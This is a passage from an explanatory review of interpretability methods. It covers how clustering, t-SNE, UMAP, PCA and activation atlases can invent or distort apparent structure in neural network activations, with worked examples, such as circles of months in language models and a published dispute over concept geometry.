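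SigClust, the method that Huang and colleagues set out to improve, tests only whether the data contain more than one cluster. It splits the data into two clusters and divides the variation within them by the total variation. It then repeats this on many datasets simulated from a single Gaussian whose variances match those of the real data, and calculates how often the simulated ratio is as low as the real one.

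This test defines a cluster as data from a single Gaussian, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that uniform data may not count as one cluster under that definition. Splitting the line of years in two leaves 25% of the variance within the clusters, whereas splitting a Gaussian leaves 36%, so SigClust would reject a single cluster even though the line has no gaps. With millions of activations, almost any departure from a Gaussian will be statistically significant. The test can also miss a real cluster, as *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) shows with a small cluster beside a much larger one. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) replaces the Gaussian with a distribution that only needs to have one peak, which is closer to what most people mean by one cluster.

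### Templates recovered from noise

The starting centres can also produce false structure. The best-known example comes from cryo-electron microscopy, in which biologists work out the shape of a molecule from many very noisy images. They commonly shift each image to best match a template, then average the shifted images. If the template is a picture of Einstein and the images contain only noise, the average looks like Einstein, although it should be blank.

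The matching step causes this. By luck, each noise image matches the template slightly better at some positions than at others, and the procedure always picks the best position. Averaging cancels the rest of the noise but keeps this small bias. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase, which is its position. *Einstein from Noise* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2024) shows that as the number of images M grows, the phases in the average converge on those of the template, with a mean squared error proportional to 1/M, so more data makes the false portrait clearer. The strengths need not match, but the face is still recognisable because phases largely determine edges and outlines.

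The exact result holds for Gaussian noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. With other kinds of noise, the phases may not fully converge, but the average still correlates positively with the template. This problem was central to a 2013 dispute over whether the images behind a published structure of an HIV molecule contained any molecules or only noise.

Balanov, Bendory and Huleihel (2024) extended the analysis to clustering in *Confirmation Bias in Gaussian Mixture Models*. They generated 2 million noise images of 100 by 100 pixels and used portraits of 12 mathematicians as templates. They assigned each image to the portrait it correlated with most and averaged each group, which amounts to one round of k-means with the portraits as starting centres. All 12 averages resembled their portraits. Expectation-maximization, the standard way to fit a mixture of Gaussians, gives each image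 a partial share in every cluster. One round of it also produced results that resembled the portraits.

Any one image resembles its template only weakly. If the templates are perpendicular and of length 1, and each pixel has a standard deviation of 1, then an image's dot products with the 12 templates are 12 independent draws from a bell curve. The largest of them averages 1.63. With enough images, each centroid has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with its template. But a single image has a length of about 100, so its cosine similarity with its best-matching template averages only 0.016, which is too low for anyone to see a mathematician in the image.

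For two templates x₀ and x₁ of length 1 with cosine similarity ρ, Balanov and colleagues prove that the first centroid converges to

(x₀ − x₁) / √(π(1 − ρ))

and the second to its negative. If the templates are exact opposites, this is 0.80 x₀, so the two centroids cut from a bell curve are a special case of the same effect. If the templates are perpendicular, each centroid is an equal mixture of one template and the negative of the other. If they are nearly identical, the centroids keep only the slight difference between them. The bias is stronger on average when the templates are less alike. With many nearly perpendicular templates in many dimensions, each centroid converges to its own template, apart from its length.

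These proofs cover a single round of k-means, which normally runs for many, but further rounds don't necessarily help. With unlimited noise samples of equal variance in all directions, each round can only return mixtures of the previous centroids, so the centroids remain mixtures of the original templates. *Expectation-maximization for low-SNR multi-reference alignment* (2025) extends the analysis of the Einstein effect to repeated rounds of expectation-maximization. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (2026) extends the analysis from shifts to rotations and reflections.

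Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. *Structure from Noise* (2025) examines noise of this kind in a related procedure that keeps only the noise samples that match a template well. The resulting centres still depend on the templates, but each template is stretched along the directions in which the noise varies most. If k-means starts from the mean activations of suspected concepts, centroids that resemble those means are not evidence for the concepts, because the resemblance could arise without any clusters. Running k-means from the same starting means on random data with the same variances and correlations would show how much resemblance to expect.

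### Concepts from clusters of image segments

In vision networks, researchers have used clustering to find the concepts behind a classifier's decisions without labelling examples by hand. Most later work builds on ACE, which Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues applied to the image classifier Inception-V3 in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). For each class, they took 50 images and cut each one three ways, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, which gives 7,250 segments per class. They enlarged each segment to the size of a full image, recorded its activation at a late layer, and sorted the activations into 25 clusters. They then kept only the 40 segments nearest to each centroid and dropped clusters that were small or came from too few images. These steps discard at least 86% of the segments, leaving at most 1,000.

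Thirty participants tried to spot the odd one out among six images. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's surviving clusters and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. But the images came from the centres of the clusters, after ACE had removed the poor matches. Ghorbani and colleagues also chose this activation space because distances in it track how similar images look to people. The 40 segments nearest to almost any crowded point would therefore probably look alike, even if no gap separated them from the rest. The test shows that the examples are coherent, but not that the network sorts segments into these groups.

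Other experiments tested whether the network uses the concepts. Removing the five most important concepts from images made the classifier wrong on more than 80% of those it had classified correctly. When Ghorbani and colleagues pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random onto a blank image, the classifier still chose the right class more than 80% of the time for 20 of the 100 classes. These results are good evidence that the segments contain something the network uses, but they don't show that the network uses the boundaries between clusters. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three concepts of similar importance, and Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents them differently or they should be one concept.

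*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) objects that ACE segments images without using the network, so the segments may not be meaningful units for the network. It also criticises ACE's many rules of thumb for discarding segments and clusters.

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, compared k-means with PCA and NMF on activations from individual positions in the image. They rebuilt the activations from each method's concepts and checked whether the classifier gave the same predictions. k-means did worst. They then asked 157 people to match a highlighted part of an image to one of five concepts, where guessing would be right 20% of the time:

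| Network and images | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

The difference between NMF and k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. PCA preserved the predictions best but gave people the least readable concepts, so a more faithful method can be less readable. People's confidence was a poor guide to either quality. In the first row, they were as confident about PCA's concepts as about the others, despite matching them correctly about half as often. Zhang and colleagues also describe how k-means can return two clusters for one concept when some activations contain it weakly and others strongly, which is another case of dividing a continuous range.

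Later methods mostly replaced k-means with other ways to find directions. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested seven of these methods, but not ACE. They multiplied each concept's score by its stated importance, added up the results for each class, and compared the predicted probabilities with the classifier's. On a task with 101 kinds of object, the best method, a sparse autoencoder, put 19.5% of the probability on the wrong classes. The method of Zhang and colleagues put 62.8% on the wrong classes, though its top class matched the classifier's for 98.9% of images. Kumar and Ahuja concluded that none of the seven was faithful.

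They suggest one reason is that most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, and the concepts then work badly on other images. ACE also treats each class separately. However, the test is demanding because it uses only five concepts per class and a simple weighted sum. It also applies only to the final layer. A method could fail the test and still have found some directions that the network uses.

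Kumar and Ahuja also criticise tests that delete concepts, including ACE's. Covering part of an image with grey makes it unnatural, so the classifier's mistakes may come from the grey patch rather than the missing concept. They showed that an earlier test without deletion gave a perfect score even when they replaced every concept's importance with a random number. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and Clifford (2025) agree that automatically extracted concepts often fail to match a model's decisions. They add a penalty to NMF that keeps predictions from the rebuilt activations close to the model's original predictions.

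### What centroids have in their favour

Clustering works well when the activations actually form groups. Fel and colleagues note that the last layer of a classifier tends to place images of the same category close together, so k-means across several categories has groups to find. ACE clusters within one category, where there is less reason to expect such groups.

Their main argument for k-means is that it replaces each activation with the centre of a group of real ones, which should keep the rebuilt activations close to the data. They measured how far rebuilt activations were from the nearest real ones in three networks. In EfficientNetV2, the score (lower is better) was 1.76 for k-means, 1.98 for NMF and 2.44 for PCA. In the other two networks, k-means and NMF tied, slightly ahead of PCA. This closeness to the data also makes centroids an attractive starting point for a larger dictionary.

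A centroid is a weighted average of real activations, so it always lies within their convex hull, the set of all such averages. The hull can include large regions with no real activations, like the middle of the ring of compass directions. But a centroid is easy to check because it comes with a list of the inputs in its cluster. A researcher can measure the distance from the centroid to the nearest real activation, and can read inputs from both the edge and the centre of the cluster.

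## Projecting activations onto two dimensions

Researchers often judge whether activations form groups by looking at a two-dimensional scatter plot. In a layer with 2,304 numbers per token, up to 2,305 activations can all be the same distance apart, but in two dimensions only three can. Every two-dimensional plot of such a layer therefore distorts some distances, and projection methods differ in which ones they distort.

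### PCA as a shadow

PCA gives the simplest map. It subtracts the mean from every activation and finds the direction along which the activations vary most. As Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, explain, each later component is the direction with the most remaining variance among those perpendicular to the earlier ones. The plot uses the first two components as its axes. If m is the mean and u₁ and u₂ are the two directions, an activation x lands at

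(u₁ · (x − m), u₂ · (x − m))

An orthogonal projection never increases distances, so two activations that are far apart on the plot are at least that far apart in the layer. An empty band between two groups on the plot is also empty in the layer. But activations that overlap on the plot may be far apart in the other 2,302 dimensions. The share of the variance that the two axes explain gives a rough idea of how much the plot leaves out.

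A plot can capture a high share of the variance without being informative about meaning. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports that in one layer of a language model, the first component alone explained 92.2% of the variance. That component was almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.99995) with the activation's length, meaning its distance from zero. Rescaling every activation to length 1 reduced the share to 26.1%, so the original plot had mostly shown which activations were long. At a later layer, the plots did not separate the paper's four kinds of text into stable clusters, yet a text's coherence could be predicted from the activations with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where guessing would give 0.5.

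Very different datasets can have the same principal components. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with a single bell-shaped cloud of points, several overlapping clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur. PCA returns the same two directions for all three, but those directions describe all of the structure only for the single cloud.

### How t-SNE and UMAP work

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) gives up on distances and preserves neighbours instead. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the procedure, which for n activations x₁, …, xₙ goes as follows:

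1. For each activation i, give every other activation j a weight that falls with distance: p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), where the sum runs over every k except i. The weights for each i add up to 1.
2. Choose each σᵢ so that the weights have a perplexity that the researcher has set in advance.
3. Combine the two weights for each pair into one input affinity, Pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.
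4. Give each activation a position yᵢ on the page and compute an output affinity for each pair, Qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹, where the sum runs over all pairs.
5. Move the positions to reduce Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ), which measures how badly the output affinities match the input ones.

Perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours with significant weight for a given activation. If 30 neighbours had equal weight and the rest had none, the perplexity would be exactly 30. Because each activation has its own σᵢ, an activation in a sparse region has about as many such neighbours as one in a crowded region, so the plot loses most of the information about density.

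The sum in step 5 increases a lot when two close neighbours are placed far apart, but only a little when two unrelated activations are placed close together. The arrangement of points within a neighbourhood is therefore more reliable than the distance between widely separated groups. The sum also has many local minima, and the one reached depends on the starting positions, so two runs on the same activations can give different plots.

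UMAP, the main alternative, links each activation to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, with weaker links to more distant ones. It then pulls linked points together on the page and pushes other pairs apart. Researchers use it for ordinary scatter plots and to lay out activation atlases, which are maps made of synthetic images. In online research notes, Morse describes the two methods as very similar because both learn local structure and reproduce it in fewer dimensions.

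### A constant that cancels

Suppose that activations form two groups, with a squared distance of 1 between any two in the same group and 4 between any two in different groups. Adding 96 to every squared distance, which makes them 97 and 100, doesn't change the t-SNE plot.

In step 1, adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies both the numerator and every term of the sum in the denominator by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²). This factor cancels, so the weights and their perplexity stay the same, and step 2 picks the same σᵢ as before. Everything after that depends only on the weights, so the constant doesn't affect it either.

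The ordinary distances in the example go from 1 and 2 to 9.85 and 10. This lowers the silhouette score, a common measure of separation, from 0.5 to 0.015. For each point, the score is the average distance to the nearest other group minus the average distance to the point's own group, divided by the larger of those two averages. If the groups are large and equal in size, the share of the variance that lies between them falls from 60% to 1.5%.

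Real activations could differ in this way. Adding 96 to every squared distance is the same as giving each activation its own dimension and moving it 6.9 units along that dimension, which adds 48 + 48 to the squared distance between any two activations. Each activation would then contain a lot of information that no other activation has, and its group would be a small part of what it represents. You can't tell from a t-SNE plot whether a layer is like this or whether the group is most of what each activation represents.

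Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset with ε times the silhouette score and exactly the same set of possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity. So even a plot with perfectly separated groups could come from data in which the groups barely differ.

They also built an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 cells with 50 measurements each. The two plots were hard to tell apart, but a table of the distances between cells showed much weaker clusters in the impostor. The order of the distances was the same in both datasets, so every cell kept its nearest neighbours in the same order. The plot was therefore right about which cells were closest to which, and would mislead only a reader who took the white space between clusters as a measure of how different they were.

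A network can still use groups that are this weakly separated. In the example with two groups, the centroids are about 1.7 apart before and after the change. Only the spread around them has grown, almost entirely perpendicular to the line between the centroids. A later layer that read activations along that line could tell the groups apart about as easily as before. A t-SNE plot exaggerates how much of the activation the groups account for, but it doesn't show whether the network uses them.

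The same cancellation can be useful because it leaves t-SNE mostly unaffected by independent noise. Such noise, with variance 1 in each of 2,000 dimensions, adds about 4,000 to the squared distance between any two activations. Bergam and colleagues drew points from two bell-shaped clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances became more alike, but the plot still showed the same two groups.

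Many researchers use PCA to reduce the number of dimensions before running t-SNE. The cancellation is then inexact, but Bergam and colleagues still found series of datasets with similar plots and very different separation. UMAP doesn't cancel a shared constant exactly either, but it removes much of it by subtracting the distance to each activation's nearest neighbour before computing the links. Its plots of the cells and their impostor looked alike apart from the positions of the islands.

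### Small changes with large effects

Almost identical data can also produce very different plots. Suppose one dataset of 200 activations has the first hundred in one group and the rest in another, while a second dataset groups the odd-numbered activations and the even-numbered ones. If the squared distances are 1 and 4 as before, adding 9,996 to all of them makes every squared distance in both datasets either 9,997 or 10,000. No pair's squared distance then differs between the datasets by more than 0.03%, yet one plot can show the first grouping and the other plot the second.

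Bergam and colleagues prove that this works for any two plots that t-SNE can produce. In their demonstration with 200 points at nearly equal distances from one another, changes of no more than about 1% produced very different plots. UMAP was also extremely unstable on these points. The example is artificial, but distances in high-dimensional data do tend to become nearly equal, so real activations may resemble it more than they appear to.

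In another experiment, Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear groups. When they added a single point at the mean of the other 400, the groups disappeared from the plot. A PCA plot of the same data hardly changed.

The mean has this effect because it is closer to most points than they are to each other. With a variance of 1 in each dimension, two points from the same cloud have a squared distance of about 4,000, while a point's squared distance from the centre of its cloud is about 2,000. If the clouds aren't too far apart, the overall mean becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every point. It then takes much of the weight that went to members of the same cloud, especially at low perplexity. Someone who adds the average activation to a dataset to see where it lands on the map could cause this by accident.

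The problem was milder in text embeddings. Bergam and colleagues found that adding 220 such points to embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics could halve the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, though several could still change the shape of its clusters considerably.

t-SNE also hides outliers. The weights in step 1 always add up to 1, so even an activation that is extremely far from all the others has neighbours with substantial weight, and step 5 pulls it towards them. Bergam and colleagues prove that, in a large dataset, the gap between one point and all the others on the plot can't exceed about 3.3 times the width of the others (or 3.3 units, if the others are less than one unit wide). In practice the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records that included 50 frauds, t-SNE mixed the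 frauds in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. A t-SNE plot is therefore a poor way to find the few inputs that a network processes unusually.

### What the recovery theorems cover

Some theorems also support t-SNE. Bergam and colleagues cite proofs by Linderman and Steinerberger and by Arora and colleagues that t-SNE shows well-separated, roughly round clusters as separate clusters. The proof by Arora and colleagues covers well-separated mixtures of many kinds of single-peaked distribution, including Gaussians.

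According to these results, if the data has clearly separate clusters, the plot will show them. Someone looking at a plot has to infer the data's structure from it, and the impostor datasets show that this inference fails, at least for the strength of the clusters. A plot without clusters also doesn't prove that the data has none. Bergam and colleagues describe 2021 work by Yang and colleagues in which t-SNE, even after reasonable tuning, failed to show the clusters in real datasets that didn't meet the theorems' conditions.

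Other methods have the same underlying problem. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma proved in 2026 that any method that maps data into a fixed small number of dimensions must, for almost all datasets, misrepresent which points are neighbours. The t-SNE paper summarises their proof.

### Arcs and waves from PCA

PCA keeps large distances better than t-SNE does, but it produces false shapes of its own when the activations have an order. Suppose that a point starts at zero and takes n steps, each in a random direction that has nothing to do with the steps before. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, prove that when there are many steps, and many more dimensions than steps, the position on component k after t steps is proportional to

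(1/k) cos(πkt / n)

and that component k explains a share 6 / (π²k²) of the variance. The first component explains 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%. A plot of the first two would therefore show 76% of the variance, and it would show a smooth curve.

If θ = πt/n, the first axis shows cos θ and the second shows half of cos 2θ. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the points lie on a parabola. Other pairs of components give looping Lissajous curves. In a test with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the plots closely matched the predicted curves.

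PCA produces the waves even though the walk itself doesn't bend or oscillate. Each step is almost perpendicular to all the others, so the squared distance between two positions is proportional to the number of steps between them, and the start and end are the farthest apart. But the start and end have the same value on the second component, as if the walk had gone somewhere and come back. The waves appear because positions close together in the order are also close together in space. The patterns that explain the most variance are therefore the ones that change most slowly along the order, and slow patterns that have different speeds and are uncorrelated with one another look like waves.

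*Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, a blog post, describes a 2016 paper that plotted a network's parameters during training and found oscillations and Lissajous curves that were hard to explain. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein made such plots for ResNet-50, and the curves from the middle of training strongly resembled those of a random walk. The first component explained more variance than it would for a random walk, which they interpret as steady movement in one direction. The arc would have appeared even without that movement.

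Activations can also form walks, because each layer in most language models adds an update to the activation it receives. If the updates at the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B were unrelated and about equal in size, a PCA plot of one token's activation at every layer would show an arc, and someone might mistake the bend for the point where the model changes from one kind of processing to another. *The purposeful drunkard*, another blog post, suggests treating the random walk as the null hypothesis for any ordered data in which each state depends on the one before.

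Smooth data produce waves even without randomness. Dyer and Kording describe a 2023 paper by Shinn, who showed that PCA finds oscillating components in signals that merely change smoothly or that are shifted slightly in time relative to one another. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a short derivation for the shifts. Suppose that every neuron has the same bump of activity z(t), but neuron i has it slightly early or late, by τᵢ. Its activity is then approximately

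aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)

where aᵢ is the size of the neuron's response and z′ is the slope of the bump. The slope is positive on the way up and negative on the way down, so it looks like one cycle of a wave, and PCA can give it a component of its own. Larger shifts add further terms with more cycles. A single event has then become several components that look like different processes.

In these false waves, each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) uses this pattern as a check. Its network had learned to predict properties of atomic nuclei, and the network's representations of the number of protons separated even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness would not produce this split, because the split requires neighbouring numbers to be far apart.

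### Circles and curves in language models

Some of the best-known pictures of language model activations are circles and curves. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found that the days of the week and the months of the year lie in order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also found a similar circle in GPT-2 for the years of the 20th century, even though 1999 isn't next to 1900.

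*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces these shapes to the text that models learn from. How often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how many months apart they are. If it depended only on that, each row in a table of similarities between months would be the previous row shifted by one place. The components of any such table are waves. Because the calendar wraps around, the waves come in pairs of equal frequency and size, a sine and a cosine, and plotting the slowest pair against each other gives a circle. Years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them, much like the arc from a random walk.

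The circle can appear without a neural network. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) counted how often the names of months occurred near each other in about 17 million words of Wikipedia and applied PCA to the resulting 12-by-12 table. The first two components, with variances of 2.17 and 1.59, formed a circle. The next two, with variances of 0.88 and 0.76, formed a second circle that goes around twice a year. The similar variances within each pair help distinguish a closed loop from an open path, since the second component of a random walk has only a quarter of the variance of the first.

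The pattern is also hard to remove. Karkada and colleagues erased every count of two months occurring together and built word representations from the remaining counts, but the months still formed a circle in the right order. This happened because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August". The months didn't form a circle when the only other words were "one" to "seventeen", which aren't seasonal.

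A circle of months in a plot is therefore good evidence of a feature of the data, but the plot doesn't show whether the network computes with it. Engels and colleagues changed activations along the circles for days and months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and report that the models use these circles to work out which day or month comes a given number of steps after another. But they also mention earlier work by Hanna and colleagues, who found that GPT-2's representations of the numbers from 0 to 100 form a U-shape that plays no causal role.

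Even when a circle originates in word counts, the network could learn it from text and then use it. Word counts also don't fully explain the circle. Karkada and colleagues derived their theory for simple word representations that ignore context, but they found that the circle in a language model becomes rounder from layer to layer when the prompt makes it clear that "May" is a month.

### A dispute over the geometry of concepts

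Claims about shapes also depend on how researchers process the vectors before plotting them. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) studied unembedding vectors. A language model has one of these for each token in its vocabulary and compares them with its final activation to score possible next tokens. The researchers first whitened the vectors, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction, and then estimated a vector for each concept from the tokens that belong to it.

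Park and colleagues claimed that models represent hierarchies of concepts with perpendicular vectors. For example, since mammals are a kind of animal, the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal". They also claimed that categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a polytope, a shape such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. They tested the theory on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

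In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues challenged both claims. They ran the original code on five groups of unrelated words (one began with toaster, penguin and jelly), and the plots showed the same right angles and polytopes as those for animals. They got similar plots when they replaced the trained unembedding vectors with random ones. Joy also appeared to be perpendicular to sadness, although the researchers expected the two to point in opposite directions.

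They offer two explanations. First, the cosine similarity of two random vectors in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n from zero, which is about 0.02 for Gemma-2B's 2,048-dimensional vectors, and whitening pushes the vectors even closer to right angles. Second, polytopes form even more easily. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and in a space this large a random vector almost never falls inside the shape formed by a few others.

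The right angles can also come from the way the concepts overlap. Suppose six tokens, a to f, have mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1. We group a, b and c into a made-up concept and treat a alone as a kind of that concept. If each concept's vector is the mean of its tokens' vectors, the larger concept has the vector m = (a + b + c)/3. The dot products m · a and m · m are both 1/3, so m · (a − m) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. The larger concept's vector is therefore perpendicular to the step from m to a, even though the hierarchy is meaningless.

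Park replied in an online comment, first disputing the result for joy and sadness. The plot used a vector for sadness and one for all emotions, but none for joy. When the joy and sadness vectors were both estimated from the same lists of words, their cosine similarity was 0.22. The cosine similarity between the sadness vector and the difference of the two was 0.68, far from the 0 of a right angle.

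Park agreed that the original experiments had lacked baselines and described new ones. When the researchers paired each concept with a random parent, the right angles disappeared, so high dimensions alone don't explain them. When they shuffled the vectors among the tokens but kept the overlap between each concept and its parent, the right angles remained, as in the made-up hierarchy above. When they then estimated each concept and its parent from separate sets of tokens to remove this overlap, the right angles remained only for the unshuffled vectors.

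This last comparison is the strongest evidence for the claim about hierarchies, because it removes the overlap and keeps the meaning. The evidence for the polytope plots is much weaker. Park replied that the contribution was to give concept vectors a meaningful length, and that the polytopes follow from this. Park also argued that tokens should gather at the corners, though in practice they were somewhat dispersed. A commenter on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language*, an earlier post about the challenge, repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. The random groups formed the same shapes, but closer to the centre than the animals did, so size may carry information that the shape does not.

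In the same discussion, one of the challengers accepted that the new results had much better controls but was still concerned about the method's implications for steering. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the surviving geometry to the same kind of word counts that produce the circle of months.

### Working rules

A t-SNE or UMAP plot is worth making several times, with different random seeds and a wide range of perplexities or numbers of neighbours. An island that appears in only some of the plots deserves little trust. An island that appears in all of them is not an accident of the layout, but it may still be barely separate from its surroundings, because the impostor datasets give the same plots at every perplexity.

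Any claim about how separate two groups are needs a measurement in the original space. The silhouette score takes a few lines of code, and comparing its value in the plot with its value in the layer shows how much the plot exaggerates the separation. Researchers can also check what share of each activation's nearest neighbours in the plot are among its nearest neighbours in the layer. For a PCA plot, they should report the share of variance on each axis and check whether the first component mainly reflects the activations' length (norm). If the activations have an order, plotting a random walk with the same number of steps and dimensions shows how much of the curve would appear even if the activations followed a random walk.

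A path across the plot is a hypothesis about the original activations. Suppose someone draws a line from a group of questions to a group of commands and labels the points along it as increasingly forceful requests. The points near the line may come from activations that are far apart in the original space, and the empty space the line crosses may not correspond to any region there. To test the idea, the researcher can write requests of increasing force, record their activations, and check whether they lie in the predicted order between the two groups in the original space. If they do, moving an activation along that route and observing the model's output would show whether the model uses that route.

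## Turning an average activation into a picture

A mean activation is a list of hundreds of numbers, so it is no easier to read than the activations it averages. Feature visualization turns such a list into an image. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels until the image strongly activates a chosen unit of the network or produces an activation close to a chosen target. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, combined this with projection and averaging to make activation atlases, maps whose tiles are synthetic pictures of average activations. An atlas has the problems of projections and means, as well as others introduced by the pictures.

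### Building an atlas

Carter and colleagues made atlases of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. For each layer, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Run one million photographs through the network and keep one activation from each, at a random position away from the edges.
2. Lay the activations out on a plane with UMAP.
3. Draw a grid over the plane and average the activations in each cell.
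4. Optimize an image for each cell so that its activation points the same way as the cell's mean.
5. Label the cell with the class that its activations support most on average.

If v is the mean and h is the activation that the image currently produces, step 4 looks for the image with the highest value of

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

The score is the dot product of an image's activation h and the target direction v, multiplied by the nth power of their cosine similarity. The dot product alone can be high for an activation that is very long but points only roughly in the direction of v. Suppose that v is (1, 0), one image produces (10, 10) and another produces (6, 0). The first image has the higher dot product, 10 against 6, even though its activation is 45 degrees away from v. With n = 2, the first image's score falls to 5, while the second's stays at 6.

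Doubling the length of v doubles every image's score, so the same image still scores highest. The picture therefore depends only on the direction of the mean. As with rescaled steering vectors, this discards the information about how similar the averaged activations are. A mean that is short because its activations mostly cancel produces as vivid a picture as a mean of nearly identical activations.

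### What each step can invent

The grid divides the plane that UMAP produces, and UMAP can place activations close together on that plane when they are far apart in the layer. A cell that contains such activations will average them. If half of a cell's patches show fur and half show water, their mean lies midway between the two, and the optimizer might draw wet fur, which none of the patches shows. Later layers may also respond to this mean in a way they don't respond to either fur or water.

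Mixed cells can also produce gradual changes that aren't in the data. If the share of water patches rises from 0% to 100% in steps of 25% across five neighbouring cells, the means move in a straight line from fur to water. The pictures can then change smoothly from fur to water, even though every activation is at one end of the line. Carter and colleagues traced several such paths in their atlases, including one from water to beach to rocky cliffs. They warn that they drew the paths on the projection afterwards and don't necessarily know how the paths run in the original space.

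"Activation Atlas" compares the size of the grid cells to the width of the bars in a histogram. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, and a bad one can hide important features in the averages. In some of the paper's atlases, the cells get smaller as the reader zooms in, which at least shows whether the feature in a tile still appears on a finer grid. The settings of UMAP or t-SNE can also change the result considerably. This makes two atlases hard to compare, even when they come from slightly different versions of one network, because similar features turn up in unrelated places.

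The optimizer produces an image for any target. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which uses the technique to interpret concept directions, notes that it "can generate arbitrary images" because no set of real examples constrains it. Optimizing only for similarity to the target often produces fine, high-frequency patterns that mean nothing to people. The usual remedy is to randomly transform the image after each step, for example by shifting or rotating it slightly, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. This brings the picture's statistics closer to those of natural images, so some of its natural look comes from the transformations rather than the network.

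The labels are averages too. For each activation h and class c, Carter and colleagues estimate the activation's contribution as

h · ∇ₕ logit_c

where logit_c is the network's score for the class and the gradient ∇ₕ says how fast that score rises with each number in h. They then average these contributions over the cell. Suppose that half of the activations contribute 4 to lemon, 3 to orange and 0 to fig, while the other half contribute 0, 3 and 4. The averages are 2, 3 and 2, so the label is "orange", although every activation supports some other class more strongly.

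In the last layer before the class scores, these contributions are exact because the scores depend linearly on the activations. In earlier layers they are approximations and depend on the rest of the photograph. Carter and colleagues call some of the labels in those layers "somewhat chaotic".

### Choosing the version that looks best

Carter and colleagues also tried forming the groups with k-means and two other clustering methods instead of a grid on a distorted map. They point out that centroids are close to clusters of real activations by definition, while the means of grid cells need not be. (The ring of compass directions is an exception to the claim about centroids.) But they found the resulting pictures "subjectively worse and less interpretable", and kept the grid.

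They also chose the grid because it lets the reader zoom in without tiles jumping to new places, which is a fair consideration for a map meant to be explored. But readability is a poor guide to which summary is closer to the network. A picture may be clear because the mean lies near something the network represents, or because averaging has removed whatever made the individual activations hard to read, and it looks the same in both cases. Once researchers have tried several methods and kept the most readable one, the atlas's readability is no longer evidence that the method is right. They could have compared the grid and k-means by measuring how far each method's means lay from the nearest real activations.

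### A baseball that turns a whale into a shark

Carter and colleagues tested some of what they saw. They made atlases from only the activations that support a particular class, and compared pairs of similar classes to find what distinguished them. In one comparison, a tile on the "great white shark" side looked like a baseball. They attribute this to a detector that responds to both a ball's red stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small photograph of a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified the image as "great white shark" instead. With a larger baseball, it classified the image as "baseball". In a shorter announcement with the same title, Carter (2019) calls this a shortcut that the network takes.

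Similarly, a shiny metal tile in the atlas for "scuba diver" supported the class "steam locomotive", apparently because the network uses the same detector for locomotives and air tanks. Adding noodles to photographs of frying pans, to make the network classify them as woks, worked less well.

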